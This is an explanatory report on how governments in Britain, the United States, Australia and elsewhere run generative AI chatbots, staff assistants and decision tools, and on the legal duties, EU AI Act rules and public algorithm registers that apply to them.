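# The duties of governments that run their own generative AI

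## What governments run and the terms needed to discuss it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in reply to a prompt. Most of it uses a large language model, a neural network that a developer trains on an enormous body of text to predict, piece by piece, how a passage continues. The developer then trains the model further to answer prompts. Because the model composes each answer instead of looking it up, it can handle questions that nobody anticipated, but it can also produce false answers that are as fluent as true ones.

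Governments have automated parts of their work for decades, but running their own generative tools is new. They use these tools for three different jobs. A *public chatbot* answers members of the public directly. A *staff assistant* helps officials draft, summarise and search. A *decision tool* produces output that contributes to a decision about a particular person or organisation. The same language model can be used for all three, so a citizen can learn much more about what is at stake from the tool's job than from the model's name.

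### Public chatbots

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, is part of the GOV.UK phone app. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind the government's website, switched it on without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and benefits, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) put the app's registered users at 563,000 a few days after the launch, so roughly one in seventy had used the chatbot before the government advertised it.

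The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a fairly typical design called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. GDS first selects current, authoritative guidance pages from GOV.UK and splits them into sections. When a user sends a message, the model classifies it, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a real question about government guidance. For a real question, a search system finds sections that match its meaning, even if the wording differs, and a ranking step favours the more current and relevant documents. The model receives those sections with instructions to answer only from them and to cite them. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes an answer, and another checks the answer afterwards.

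GDS therefore controls what information the model is given, but does not fully control how the model uses it. Trendall reports that GDS has claimed 90% accuracy in tests. When GOV.UK covers only part of a question, GDS prefers a partial answer to a misleading one, and it designed the chatbot not to give advice. People without a suitable smartphone cannot use the chatbot for now, but the guidance it draws on is still available on the open website.

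The United States followed on 29 September 2026 with America.gov, a website that opens on a chat box. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and accepts spoken questions in English, Spanish and French. People can also upload a letter from an agency and ask about it, and they don't need an account. On launch day, President Trump signed an order directing all agencies to integrate their websites with America.gov, according to *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (The Express Tribune, 2026), so the government clearly intends the site to be the main entry point to its online services.

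The National Design Studio, a White House team, built America.gov, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's shared property and purchasing, operates it. Google is a technology partner. Kelly (2026), in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, says the aim is to help 100 million people reach federal services faster with Gemini, Google's family of models. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, notes that the US chief design officer, Joe Gebbia, has named Elon Musk's Grok alongside Gemini as a model the site uses, though the site itself does not prominently identify its models.

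Scribner also reports that on launch day the chatbot at first contradicted some of the president's claims, stating for instance that Joe Biden won the 2020 election. Later it began declining some political questions. An operator can make such a change by rewriting the instructions or filters around a model, without changing the model. Whoever controls those instructions therefore decides much of what the state tells people through the chatbot.

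America.gov currently only provides information. Its operators promise that people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027. Errors would then be considerably more serious, because a mistake in an answer could end up in an application.

Singapore is at an earlier stage. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reported the trial on 21 August and said that, according to the government, the chatbot does not replace helplines or officers. Three public bodies developed it with OpenAI. The Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service* describes a tool that makes personalised recommendations based on people's needs and circumstances. SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* is more cautious, warning users that the chatbot does not assess eligibility, make decisions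 or submit applications, and sending them to the responsible agency for personalised advice. The two descriptions are in tension, because a parent who receives a recommendation based on her circumstances may well take it as a sign that she qualifies.

### Staff assistants

Staff assistants are easy to overlook because the public never sees them. A large example is Australia's GovAI Chat, which lets federal civil servants chat with a choice of commercial models. GovAI, the government programme that runs it, suggests using it to draft emails and briefs, summarise documents, analyse data and make sense of policies. Staff are supposed to check every response before using it in official work.

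The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, announced the tool in November 2025. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing (APS stands for Australian Public Service), gives the rest of the timetable. A first trial opened on 28 April 2026 with room for 5,000 staff, and the department planned a second for up to 20,000. The first trial closed on 30 June, and the second was due to start on 27 July. These figures are limits and don't show how many staff use the tool. The government has set aside 166.4 million Australian dollars over three years for GovAI Chat and the wider platform it runs on.

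In both trials, staff may enter only public information and material marked OFFICIAL, the classification for routine government business. The system logs what they do. GovAI also promises that the companies behind the models will not keep staff prompts or documents to train models.

### Decision tools

Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs is piloting the Claims Document Reader. Veterans who seek compensation submit long files of medical and service records, and the tool helps staff find, organise and review the relevant parts. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims* put the caseload at 82,645 former service personnel when the department was preparing to test an earlier prototype. The pilot had begun by 1 April 2026, and veterans take part only if they give informed consent.

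A tool counts as a decision tool if its output feeds into a decision, even if it doesn't make the decision itself. The Reader meets this definition, though the department would probably object to the label. The department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* rules out using AI to make decisions. The Reader doesn't recommend an outcome, and delegates, the officials with legal power to decide claims, assess the evidence directly. But if the Reader leaves a scan result out of its summary of a long file, the veteran depends on the delegate finding that result unaided, and a delegate with a long queue has good reason to trust the summary.

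Some decision tools are not generative. Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) describes the US Department of Veterans Affairs' Automated Decision Support tool as powered by machine learning, and the department plans to extend it to more types of claim. Machine learning covers any software that learns patterns from data, including much that doesn't generate text. Whether the tool is generative may not matter much to a veteran waiting on a claim, since in both countries software shapes the work that leads to the decision.

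### The same software can change jobs

On Monday, an official in an Australian grants office might ask GovAI Chat, a staff assistant, to check the draft rules of a new grant scheme for missing criteria, which is one of the tasks GovAI suggests. On Thursday, she might paste in the finished rules and an application from a village sports club, and ask which criteria the club fails to meet. She might then read the list, agree with it and refuse the grant.

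GovAI Chat was a decision tool on Thursday because its output fed into a decision about a particular organisation, even though the software was the same as on Monday. The security limit would not necessarily have stopped her, because a sports club's application may contain nothing above OFFICIAL. Nobody had bought, built or switched on anything new, so nothing prompted anyone to reassess the risks. The Claims Document Reader is much easier to notice, because the department built it for claims and gave it its own pilot.

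Even an attentive department can find it hard to classify its AI use, which Australian agencies do by "usage pattern". APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, a log of changes to the department's statement with summaries written by a language model, shows that the pattern "decision making and administrative action" was added in February 2026 and removed in August, by which time the Reader was in its pilot. The department now lists only analytics and workplace productivity. Both labels are defensible for software that organises documents, but they poorly describe what is at stake for the person the documents are about.

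### What "building it" usually means

In the press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), the British government called GOV.UK Chat the most comprehensive "government-built chat tool in the world". The phrase is fair if readers know which parts the government built. GDS wrote the application, prepared the guidance, designed the filters and runs the tests. Anthropic, an American company, made the language model. Amazon supplies the cloud service and the model that turns text into numbers so that the search system can compare meanings.

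The same pattern holds in Australia, though reports have made this unclear. The Department of Finance's *GovAI Chat alpha trial now open* describes commercial models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, brought into a government environment. Shteyman, in *Purpose-built public servant chatbot in federal AI push*, instead described GovAI Chat as trained on government data. Training a model on data changes the model, while giving it documents to work from does not. When governments speak of building their own AI, they usually mean a company's model with a government interface, government data and hosting under government control.

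An ordinary software licence gives a public body less control. The Australian veterans' department also holds licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. The department can choose settings and safeguards, but Microsoft designs the product and decides how it develops. Such licences can be cheap at first. FedScoop's *Trump targets federal web design in new executive order* reports that Google has offered American agencies its ready-made Gemini for Government for 47 cents.

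Governments that build the outer layers mainly gain the freedom to change the model inside. GDS kept its own product while moving from the technology behind ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude. Australia made this freedom an explicit aim. The OECD's database entry *GovAI Chat* (2026) lists hosting inside Australia and a choice of models, which reduces dependence on any single vendor, among the platform's differences from commercial tools. The platform opened with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reported a sizable expansion.

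They do not gain knowledge of the model itself. A state would have to train its own model for that, which is rare. Switzerland comes close. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to train a language model called Apertus on a public supercomputer. They released it in September 2025 with open documentation of its training data and methods. These are public research institutions, not a ministry, but a Swiss agency that used Apertus could find out what kind of text it was trained on. An agency that uses a closed commercial model has to rely on what the company discloses voluntarily or under contract.

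### Who is responsible, and the words for checking them

Two terms from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, are useful for dividing up responsibility, even outside Europe. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. One body can be both, as GDS is for GOV.UK Chat, although Anthropic is the provider of the model inside it. The veterans' department is only a deployer of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft is the provider. A government that builds its own system around a company's model therefore becomes a provider, a role it could have left to the vendor.

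A *register* is a published list of the AI or algorithmic systems that public bodies use. Australia's finance department is designing what it calls a central register of completed AI assessments, so that agencies can share them. If only officials can read it, it may save agencies a lot of duplicated work, but the sports club could not use it to find out that an AI tool helped to assess its application.

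An *impact assessment* is a structured written study of whom a system may harm and how. Officials write it before they start using the system and update it later. It is hard for the grants office to know which use to assess. A study of GovAI Chat as a drafting aid would cover leaks and clumsy letters, but could easily miss the harm to a refused applicant.

*Judicial review* is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided wisely. If the sports club went to court, the judge would ask whether the official had the power to refuse the grant, followed a fair procedure and considered what the law required her to.

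## Why the state's duties differ from a company's

A government grants office has far less freedom than a private foundation to refuse a village sports club, because the office spends public money under powers that a legislature gave it for a particular purpose. A foundation could refuse the club because its trustees prefer to fund chess. It would not normally have to hear the club's case, give reasons or disclose its files, and if its staff had let a chatbot choose the recipients, the club would probably have no legal complaint.

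Public law is the set of rules that bind public bodies. *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption*, a note on British regulators by the law firm Jenner & Block, gives the general standard that a public body's decisions must be fair, reasonable, proportionate and lawful. These duties are much older than generative AI, and they apply whether or not an official uses a language model to reach a decision.

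### Public duties and their nearest private equivalents

The details vary by country. The table gives the usual position in Europe and in common-law countries such as Britain, Australia and the United States.

| Duty | What a public body must do | Nearest duty on a private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Act only where the law gives it a power, and for the purpose of that power | Obey the law and its contracts; otherwise it may do as it likes |
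| Fair hearing | Let people answer the case against them before it decides | Usually none, unless a contract or employment law provides one |
| Reasons | Explain many decisions, though not all | Usually none; US lenders, for example, must say why they refused credit |
| Constitutional and human rights | Respect them directly, or a court may intervene | Mostly indirect, through ordinary statutes such as privacy law |
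| Equal treatment | Treat like cases alike and avoid discrimination | Avoid discrimination on grounds such as race or sex; otherwise choose its customers freely |
| Records | Preserve records of its business under archive laws | Keep accounts, tax records and, in Europe, records of how it uses personal data |
| Information requests | Release documents to people who ask, with exemptions | Give individuals their own personal data, where data protection law applies |

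The difference in legal powers matters most for AI. A company may use a chatbot for anything the law does not forbid, but a public body needs legal authority for what it does. The legislature often gives the power to decide to a particular official, and if that official simply adopts a tool's answer, she has arguably not exercised her power.

Generative AI also strains the duty to give reasons. A language model can explain equally fluently why an application fails and why it succeeds, so well-written reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be that anyone reasoned about the case. It strains the right to a hearing too. Jenner & Block point out that fairness can oblige a public body to tell people what information it intends to rely on. If an official relies on an AI summary of a veteran's file, the veteran needs to see the summary as well as the file so that he can find out what the summary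 leaves out.

Private duties are in some ways stronger than public ones. A customer usually has a contract, consumer law requires firms to provide services with reasonable care, and a customer who wins in court can often get money. Someone who claims a benefit has no contract with the benefits office, and a court that finds the refusal unlawful will often just tell the office to decide again. Discrimination and data protection law bind companies and the state in much the same way.

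### A public authority under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly assigns duties by role and use, so a city hall and a bank that do the same thing with AI face mostly the same rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that a public authority that builds its own chatbot has a provider's duties.

For most public chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The European Commission's online text of *Article 50* requires providers to build this notice into the system and give it no later than the first interaction. They may leave it out only if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they were talking to a machine. Because the duty falls on the provider, a city that runs a vendor's chatbot under the vendor's name depends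 on the vendor to build in the notice.

Article 50 also affects staff assistants. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission's answers to common questions, counts public administration and services among those matters, so a ministry's AI-written page about a new benefit would need a label. The ministry can omit the label if a person with relevant knowledge reviews the substance, not just the spelling, and someone holds legal responsibility for publication. Most ministries would presumably claim that they review what they publish, so these labels may be rare. A reader who sees no label cannot tell how careful the review was.

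The heavier duties attach to *high-risk* systems. These include AI for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who gets essential public benefits, policing, migration control, hiring and credit scoring. Providers of such systems must manage risks, document the design, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the deployer's share:

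- Follow the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- Monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them.
- Tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

*Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, states that a person seriously affected by such a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in it. All these duties apply to a bank that scores loan applicants as well as to a benefits office.

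Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf must register their use of an Annex III system in an EU database before they start using it. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead. Providers must register their systems too, but private deployers have no duty to register their use, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database. Under Article 26(8), a public authority that finds that a system is missing from the database must not use it. Public deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights under Article 27, as must some private ones.

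These rules are a poor fit for assistants that staff use for different tasks. They would do little for the sports club, because Annex III covers benefits for individuals, not grants to clubs. But if an official used the same assistant to judge a disabled woman's claim for housing support, that use could well be high-risk. Under Article 25, whoever changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider, so the office could take on all of a provider's duties because of what its staff typed into the assistant.

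The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, addresses part of this problem. The original company must give the new provider technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. But the company is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors therefore have an incentive to include this restriction. If an office's staff ignored it, the office would have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them.

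### The exceptions for policing and migration

The notice duty does not cover AI systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026), the authorisation must come from EU or national law, and the exception permits, for example, an undercover AI agent. A chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must still identify itself as a machine.

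Registration rules also differ for police, migration, asylum and border authorities, which register high-risk systems in a non-public section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Deployers in these fields give their contact details and a link to the provider's entry, but not the summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection assessments that other public deployers must supply, so even officials with access to the section get less information.

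The Act is stricter on police when they use AI to identify a suspect from recorded footage. They generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

The registration exception depends on the field of work instead of the need for secrecy, so it hides a tool that an asylum office applies to every applicant as thoroughly as it hides an undercover AI agent. The agent would be useless if people knew what it was, but the asylum tool needs much less secrecy. Although the office might have good reason to hide exactly what the tool looks for, telling the public that the tool exists wouldn't help anyone evade it.

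### Which dates apply after the 2026 amendments

The July 2026 amendments postponed most high-risk duties. Lawmakers gave late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Notice of talking to a machine; labels on published AI text | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
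| Provider and deployer duties for Annex III systems, including Article 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Older AI components of the EU's large shared IT systems | 31 December 2030 |

The last date comes from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text. The shared systems include databases used by border and police authorities.

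Registration is missing from the table because its start date is unclear. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 49 is in Section 5, so on a literal reading public authorities have had to register since 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1, which does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. An authority could argue that it has nothing to register until then. The ban on using unregistered systems is in Article 26, which is also postponed until December 2027, and few authorities are likely to register early without it.

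The Act treats older systems more strictly when they are meant for the state. A private firm that has a high-risk system in service before the new rules start can keep it exempt indefinitely, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. That deadline is still generous, since a benefits office that installs a tool in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply.

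Governments may also face weaker enforcement. A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities.

### The argument for stricter duties

The case for asking more of the state than of a company has four premises:

1. Public bodies can coerce. They tax, fine, detain and deport, and they can withhold money that people need to live on.
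2. People cannot switch provider. A customer who distrusts a bank's chatbot can change banks, but nobody can choose a different tax office.
3. The state also writes the rules, including the rules for its own AI.
4. Anyone who holds power over people who can neither refuse it nor leave owes them a justification, and someone independent should be able to check it.

If these claims are true, duties adequate for a firm in a competitive market are not enough for a public body. In a foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme similarly concludes that the standards of responsible AI should bind both companies in regulated markets and governments when they use their authority over people.

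Because the state can coerce people, it should have legal authority for what it does and give those affected a hearing and reasons. Disclosure also matters more because people can't switch to another state provider. A dissatisfied customer can leave a company without learning how its software works, but a dissatisfied claimant has to challenge the decision and needs that information to do so. The state's control of the rules is a reason for oversight by courts and independent regulators, since a government that breaks its own AI policy could otherwise just rewrite it.

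The argument also applies unevenly to the three jobs that governments give AI. It applies fully to a decision tool but has little to do with a staff assistant that shortens an email. A public chatbot that only gives information falls in between, because it coerces nobody and people can often read the guidance elsewhere, but they have good reason to treat its answer as official. The argument therefore supports strict duties for some uses but does not show that every government AI tool needs them.

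The power of some large firms partly resembles the state's. A worker in a town with one big employer cannot easily leave, and someone whom every lender rejects because of the same credit score has no real choice of bank. The resemblance is limited, because even a very large company cannot imprison its customers. It is a reason to raise the duties of those firms, not to lower the state's. The EU AI Act already goes some way in this direction by treating hiring and credit scoring as high-risk.

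Elections are a poor check on individual decisions made with a government's AI. Voters can remove a government whose AI they dislike, which they can't do to a company's board, and for some questions, such as how much to spend on a public chatbot, an election may well be the right check. But voters judge a government's whole record every few years, and a tool that wrongly refuses 400 people will rarely change the result. Asylum seekers generally cannot vote. Voters also cannot punish a use of AI they have never heard of, so accountability through elections depends on disclosure.

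The hardest reply to answer is that delay harms people who need services. If the Australian veterans' document reader works, each month of paperwork before its launch leaves some veterans waiting longer for money the state owes them. Jenner & Block respond that haste could also cause delays, because people will challenge bad AI-assisted decisions in court. That prediction is plausible, but it comes from a law firm and has no figures to support it.

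Some of these duties take much longer than others. Publicly disclosing a tool or telling a claimant about it takes little time, so delay is a weak argument against disclosure. Extensive testing and assessment can take months, so delay is a more serious objection to them, especially for tools that do little harm when they fail. That is a good argument for matching these slower safeguards to the harm a tool could do.

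### What governments ask of themselves

If the argument is sound, governments should generally disclose more about their AI than they require from firms. The best available survey suggests that most do not. Adams and colleagues assessed 135 countries, using data from November 2023 to September 2025, and found that 18% (about 24) require disclosure of government algorithmic systems. No other policy indicator in the survey scored lower. By contrast, 58% had some framework on AI transparency, the highest score for any indicator.

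The exceptions include Canada, Colombia and the Netherlands. Colombia's 2025 directive requires public bodies to publish at least a system's purpose, the data it uses and who developed it.

Few governments have a specific duty to disclose their own algorithmic systems, according to figures from Adams and colleagues. The researchers conclude that governments regulate AI transparency without applying the same standards to themselves, which is a slightly stronger claim than their figures support. A general transparency framework may cover public bodies as well as firms, as Article 50 does, so the gap of 40 percentage points does not measure how many governments exempt themselves. Many of the frameworks are also non-binding or unused. In 60% of the cases with a transparency framework, the researchers found no evidence of meaningful implementation, so firms in those countries may face few real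 demands too. The figures cover algorithmic systems in general, and the share for generative AI could differ.

Opp warns against reading low scores as a simple lack of ambition, since many poorer countries lack money and technical staff. That warning is fair for audits and oversight bodies but less convincing for disclosure. A basic list of systems costs little to publish, although a government must first know what its agencies run.

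People can easily overlook the state's own duties, as an example from Australia shows. A new transparency rule for automated decisions takes effect there on 10 December 2026, and it covers government agencies as well as companies. The *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, places the duty on "APP entities". The Privacy Act 1988 defines an APP entity as "an agency or organisation", and agencies include federal departments. The law firm MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* also reads the duty as covering both. However, *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) describes it as a requirement on companies and leaves out agencies.

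Agencies and firms need only state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what kinds of decisions they make with it. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect an individual, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The veterans' document reader might meet that test, since it organises the evidence officials use to make decisions. Even then, a veteran would find only a general description in a privacy policy and would not be told that the tool had handled his own file.

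Australian agencies also have an older duty that firms do not share. Freedom of information law requires them to publish operational information, which in the view of the regulator, the OAIC, includes their use of automated decision-making. The OAIC checked 23 agencies' websites in October 2025, and its *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies* acknowledges that agencies need more guidance to meet their existing obligations. Mondaq's *Automated decision-making and public reporting* reports the regulator's advice that agencies should publish a list of the decisions for which they use automation, with examples, and the policies that govern that use.

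## Public registers of government AI

Governments publish registers before anyone asks, so a register should help people who can't make good use of freedom of information law because they don't suspect anything or don't know which office to ask. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) traces the idea to Amsterdam and Helsinki, which published the first city registers in September 2020. By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, had counted 69 active repositories worldwide.

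How much the public can learn from a register depends on the rules about who reports and on what. Britain has written its rules down in some detail, so its register is a good example of how a department's system comes to be listed on a public web page.

### Who must report, and which tools count

Britain's register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that the government first published in November 2021. Its use was voluntary at first, and nearly all public bodies ignored it. In February 2024 the government made it mandatory for departments. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by May 2025, of which 53 had appeared in the previous 12 months, so the voluntary years had produced about six.

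The duty comes from a government policy, not an Act of Parliament. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers all government departments, as well as arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers) that serve the public directly or routinely deal with it. This includes the prison service, for example, but excludes bodies outside freedom of information law. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends the ATRS to the rest of the public sector. Some councils publish records anyway. Camden, in London, has one for a tool that finds tenants who are falling behind on their rent.

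A tool needs a record if it does either of these things:

- It has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect".
- It interacts directly with the general public.

The first test covers any tool that "meaningfully assists" a decision, so a department can't avoid the register by having an official sign off the result. The tool's technical sophistication doesn't matter. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record when an archive uses it on old documents, but it does when a department uses it on paper application forms, because applicants with unusual handwriting might be disadvantaged. The test excludes models that inform broad policy, such as forecasts of demand for a service. Departments must record a tool once it reaches its pilot and update the record when they retire it.

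Most staff assistants fall outside the policy's scope. Its examples of excluded uses are civil servants' ad-hoc use of Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise meetings, a chatbot for internal IT support, and a tool that drafts emails and financial reports. The policy excludes these on the grounds that none involves a significant decision or direct contact with the public. But it covers a language model that summarises responses to a government consultation, even though officials read the summary and decide for themselves. A British version of the Australian veterans' document reader would almost certainly need a record.

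These lines are sensible for software with one job, but officials can use a staff assistant for whatever task they choose. Suppose the grants official who pasted in the sports club's application worked for a British department. Her prompt would meaningfully assist a decision about a particular organisation, so on its face that use passes the first test. But the policy expects one record per tool, her department regards the tool as a drafting aid, and nobody will write a register entry because of a single prompt.

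The department could still publish a voluntary record for the assistant, which the policy allows, and include the rules on what staff may use it for. The club would then at least know that the assistant existed and whether the official had broken a rule.

### From a department's list to a published page

Each department names one person to find all its tools that meet the test. For each tool, a lead then collects information from the staff who use it, the technical team and any supplier. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance (2023), most teams take three to five hours to write the record once they have the information. This estimate helps answer officials who object that registers are a burden, but it leaves out the time spent getting information from suppliers.

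The template has two tiers. The first describes the tool in a few sentences for the general public. The second, for journalists, campaigners and other officials, covers ownership, purpose, the tool's place in decisions, technical details, data and risks. GDS revised the template in May 2025, partly to suit language models that a company has already trained.

Lawyers, data ethics staff, press officers and senior managers may all need to clear a record's text. The guidance warns that a record may attract media attention and advises departments to get their communications team's approval before submitting it. This is ordinary caution, but it lets the people most worried about bad publicity edit a document meant to allow scrutiny.

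The lead finally sends the record to the ATRS team at GDS, which comments on drafts and uploads the finished version. Neither the policy nor the guidance requires anyone to compare the record with the tool. Peljto and colleagues note that this is common, since the body using a system typically fills in the entry and no independent check is required.

To decide what to withhold, the department imagines that someone has made a freedom of information request for the complete record. If it would release the whole record, it publishes it in full. If it would black out some passages, it removes them or makes them vaguer. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing. Under the policy, departments should rarely cite commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold information, and should warn suppliers in the tender that information may be disclosed.

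When the request is imaginary, no requester can challenge the department, which both makes the case for secrecy and decides it. A real requester can complain to the Information Commissioner about a refusal. A reader who finds a suspiciously vague field can follow up with a real request, but has nothing to follow up if the whole record is missing.

The policy sets no penalty for a department that fails to report, so the Government Digital Service (GDS) has to rely on persuasion and deadlines. Its *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March that year. GDS calls the result "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. That is too generous, because the list was nine months old, left out arm's-length bodies such as the prison service, and contained only the tools that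 departments had noticed.

The register is growing. GOV.UK's index page *Document type* listed 155 ATRS pages in June 2026. Das and Guha (2026) collected 133 British records at about the same time for *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*.

### The record for GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat clearly belongs on the register because it interacts directly with the public. Its record, *GOV.UK Chat*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), appeared on 7 October 2025, months before the public launch. GDS, which is part of DSIT, runs the register, so the same organisation built the tool, described it and published the description.

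| Field | What GDS entered |
|---|---|
| Owner | GDS's AI team, with the Director of Products and Services as senior responsible owner |
| Third parties | Anthropic, for advice and engineering support |
| Benefits | In a private test, faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, and comparable to its search engine |
| Human review | Users can see the source pages, and GDS encourages them to check the answer |
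| Scale of use | At most 2,000 users for four weeks, after which GDS removes access |
| Appeals | None, because the tool neither makes nor assists decisions |
| Models | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Titan, with exact version numbers |
| Performance | A description of the test methods |
| Data | About 100,000 GOV.UK pages; GDS stores users' questions and the answers for 12 months |
| Impact assessments | A data protection assessment and two security checks, all completed in September 2025 |
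| Risks | Users who manipulate the chatbot into misbehaving, and inaccurate answers |

Much of this is useful to outsiders, who can identify the accountable director and look up known weaknesses in that version of the model. GDS also concedes that the chatbot was only "comparable" to ordinary search, and that its security tests could not rule out successful manipulation.

Other answers are weak. The human review field is meant to show where an official might catch a mistake, but GDS answers that the user might catch it. Under third parties, GDS names Anthropic but not Amazon. It mentions in the detailed description that Amazon hosts the system, but discloses only in the technical fields that Amazon also supplies one of the two models.

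In the performance field, GDS describes how it tests the chatbot with automated scoring, manual checks and deliberate attacks, but gives no scores. Further down, it writes that the chatbot is "beating industry standards", without naming a standard or giving a number. GDS has publicly claimed 90% accuracy elsewhere, so it evidently doesn't regard the figure as secret.

GDS lists the three assessments by name and completion date but does not link to them or report their findings. It describes one privacy safeguard in detail. Software scans each question for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers, and rejects any question that contains one. This scan would miss an illness that a user described in ordinary words. A second filter checks the answer, but by then the system has already stored the question.

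The record's most serious defect is that it went out of date. In June 2026 it still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. By then the chatbot had officially launched in an app with more than half a million registered users, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) had written publicly about widening access. Anyone who relied on the register would have concluded that GDS had switched the chatbot off. The team that runs the register did not keep its own flagship entry current, so the records from busier departments probably deserve some suspicion too.

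### How Canada, the Netherlands and Australia do it

Few governments besides Britain's require entries. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. Only three reported a mandatory list of uses, and another ten had lists that agencies could contribute to voluntarily.

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses every entry. Australia has no public register of systems and instead requires each agency to publish an "AI transparency statement" about itself. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) examines this duty a few months after it took effect. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, which also includes algorithms that municipalities use.

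| Country | Force | What one entry covers | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mandatory for central government, by policy | A tool in pilot or live use | 133 to 155 records | Long template with model details, appeals and risks |
| Canada | A government commitment to transparency | A system, including many still in development | 409 systems from 42 institutions | Purpose, users, status, vendor, data sources, expected results |
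| Netherlands | Voluntary standard | An algorithm, generative or not | 1,507 records | Purpose, legal basis, risks, impact assessments |
| Australia | Mandatory for most federal agencies, by policy | A whole agency | Just over 100 statements | Types of AI use, oversight, compliance with policy |

About 86% of the AI systems on Canada's public register are for government employees, and Britain's rules would exclude many of them from its own register. Canadians can therefore find out that a department has a drafting assistant, which people in Britain usually can't.

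The Canadian entries are much less detailed, however. One describes Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that uses 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the entry about what officers do when the tool flags something. Britain's questions about human review and appeals would help a traveller flagged by mistake more, provided the border agency answered them and didn't claim an exemption.

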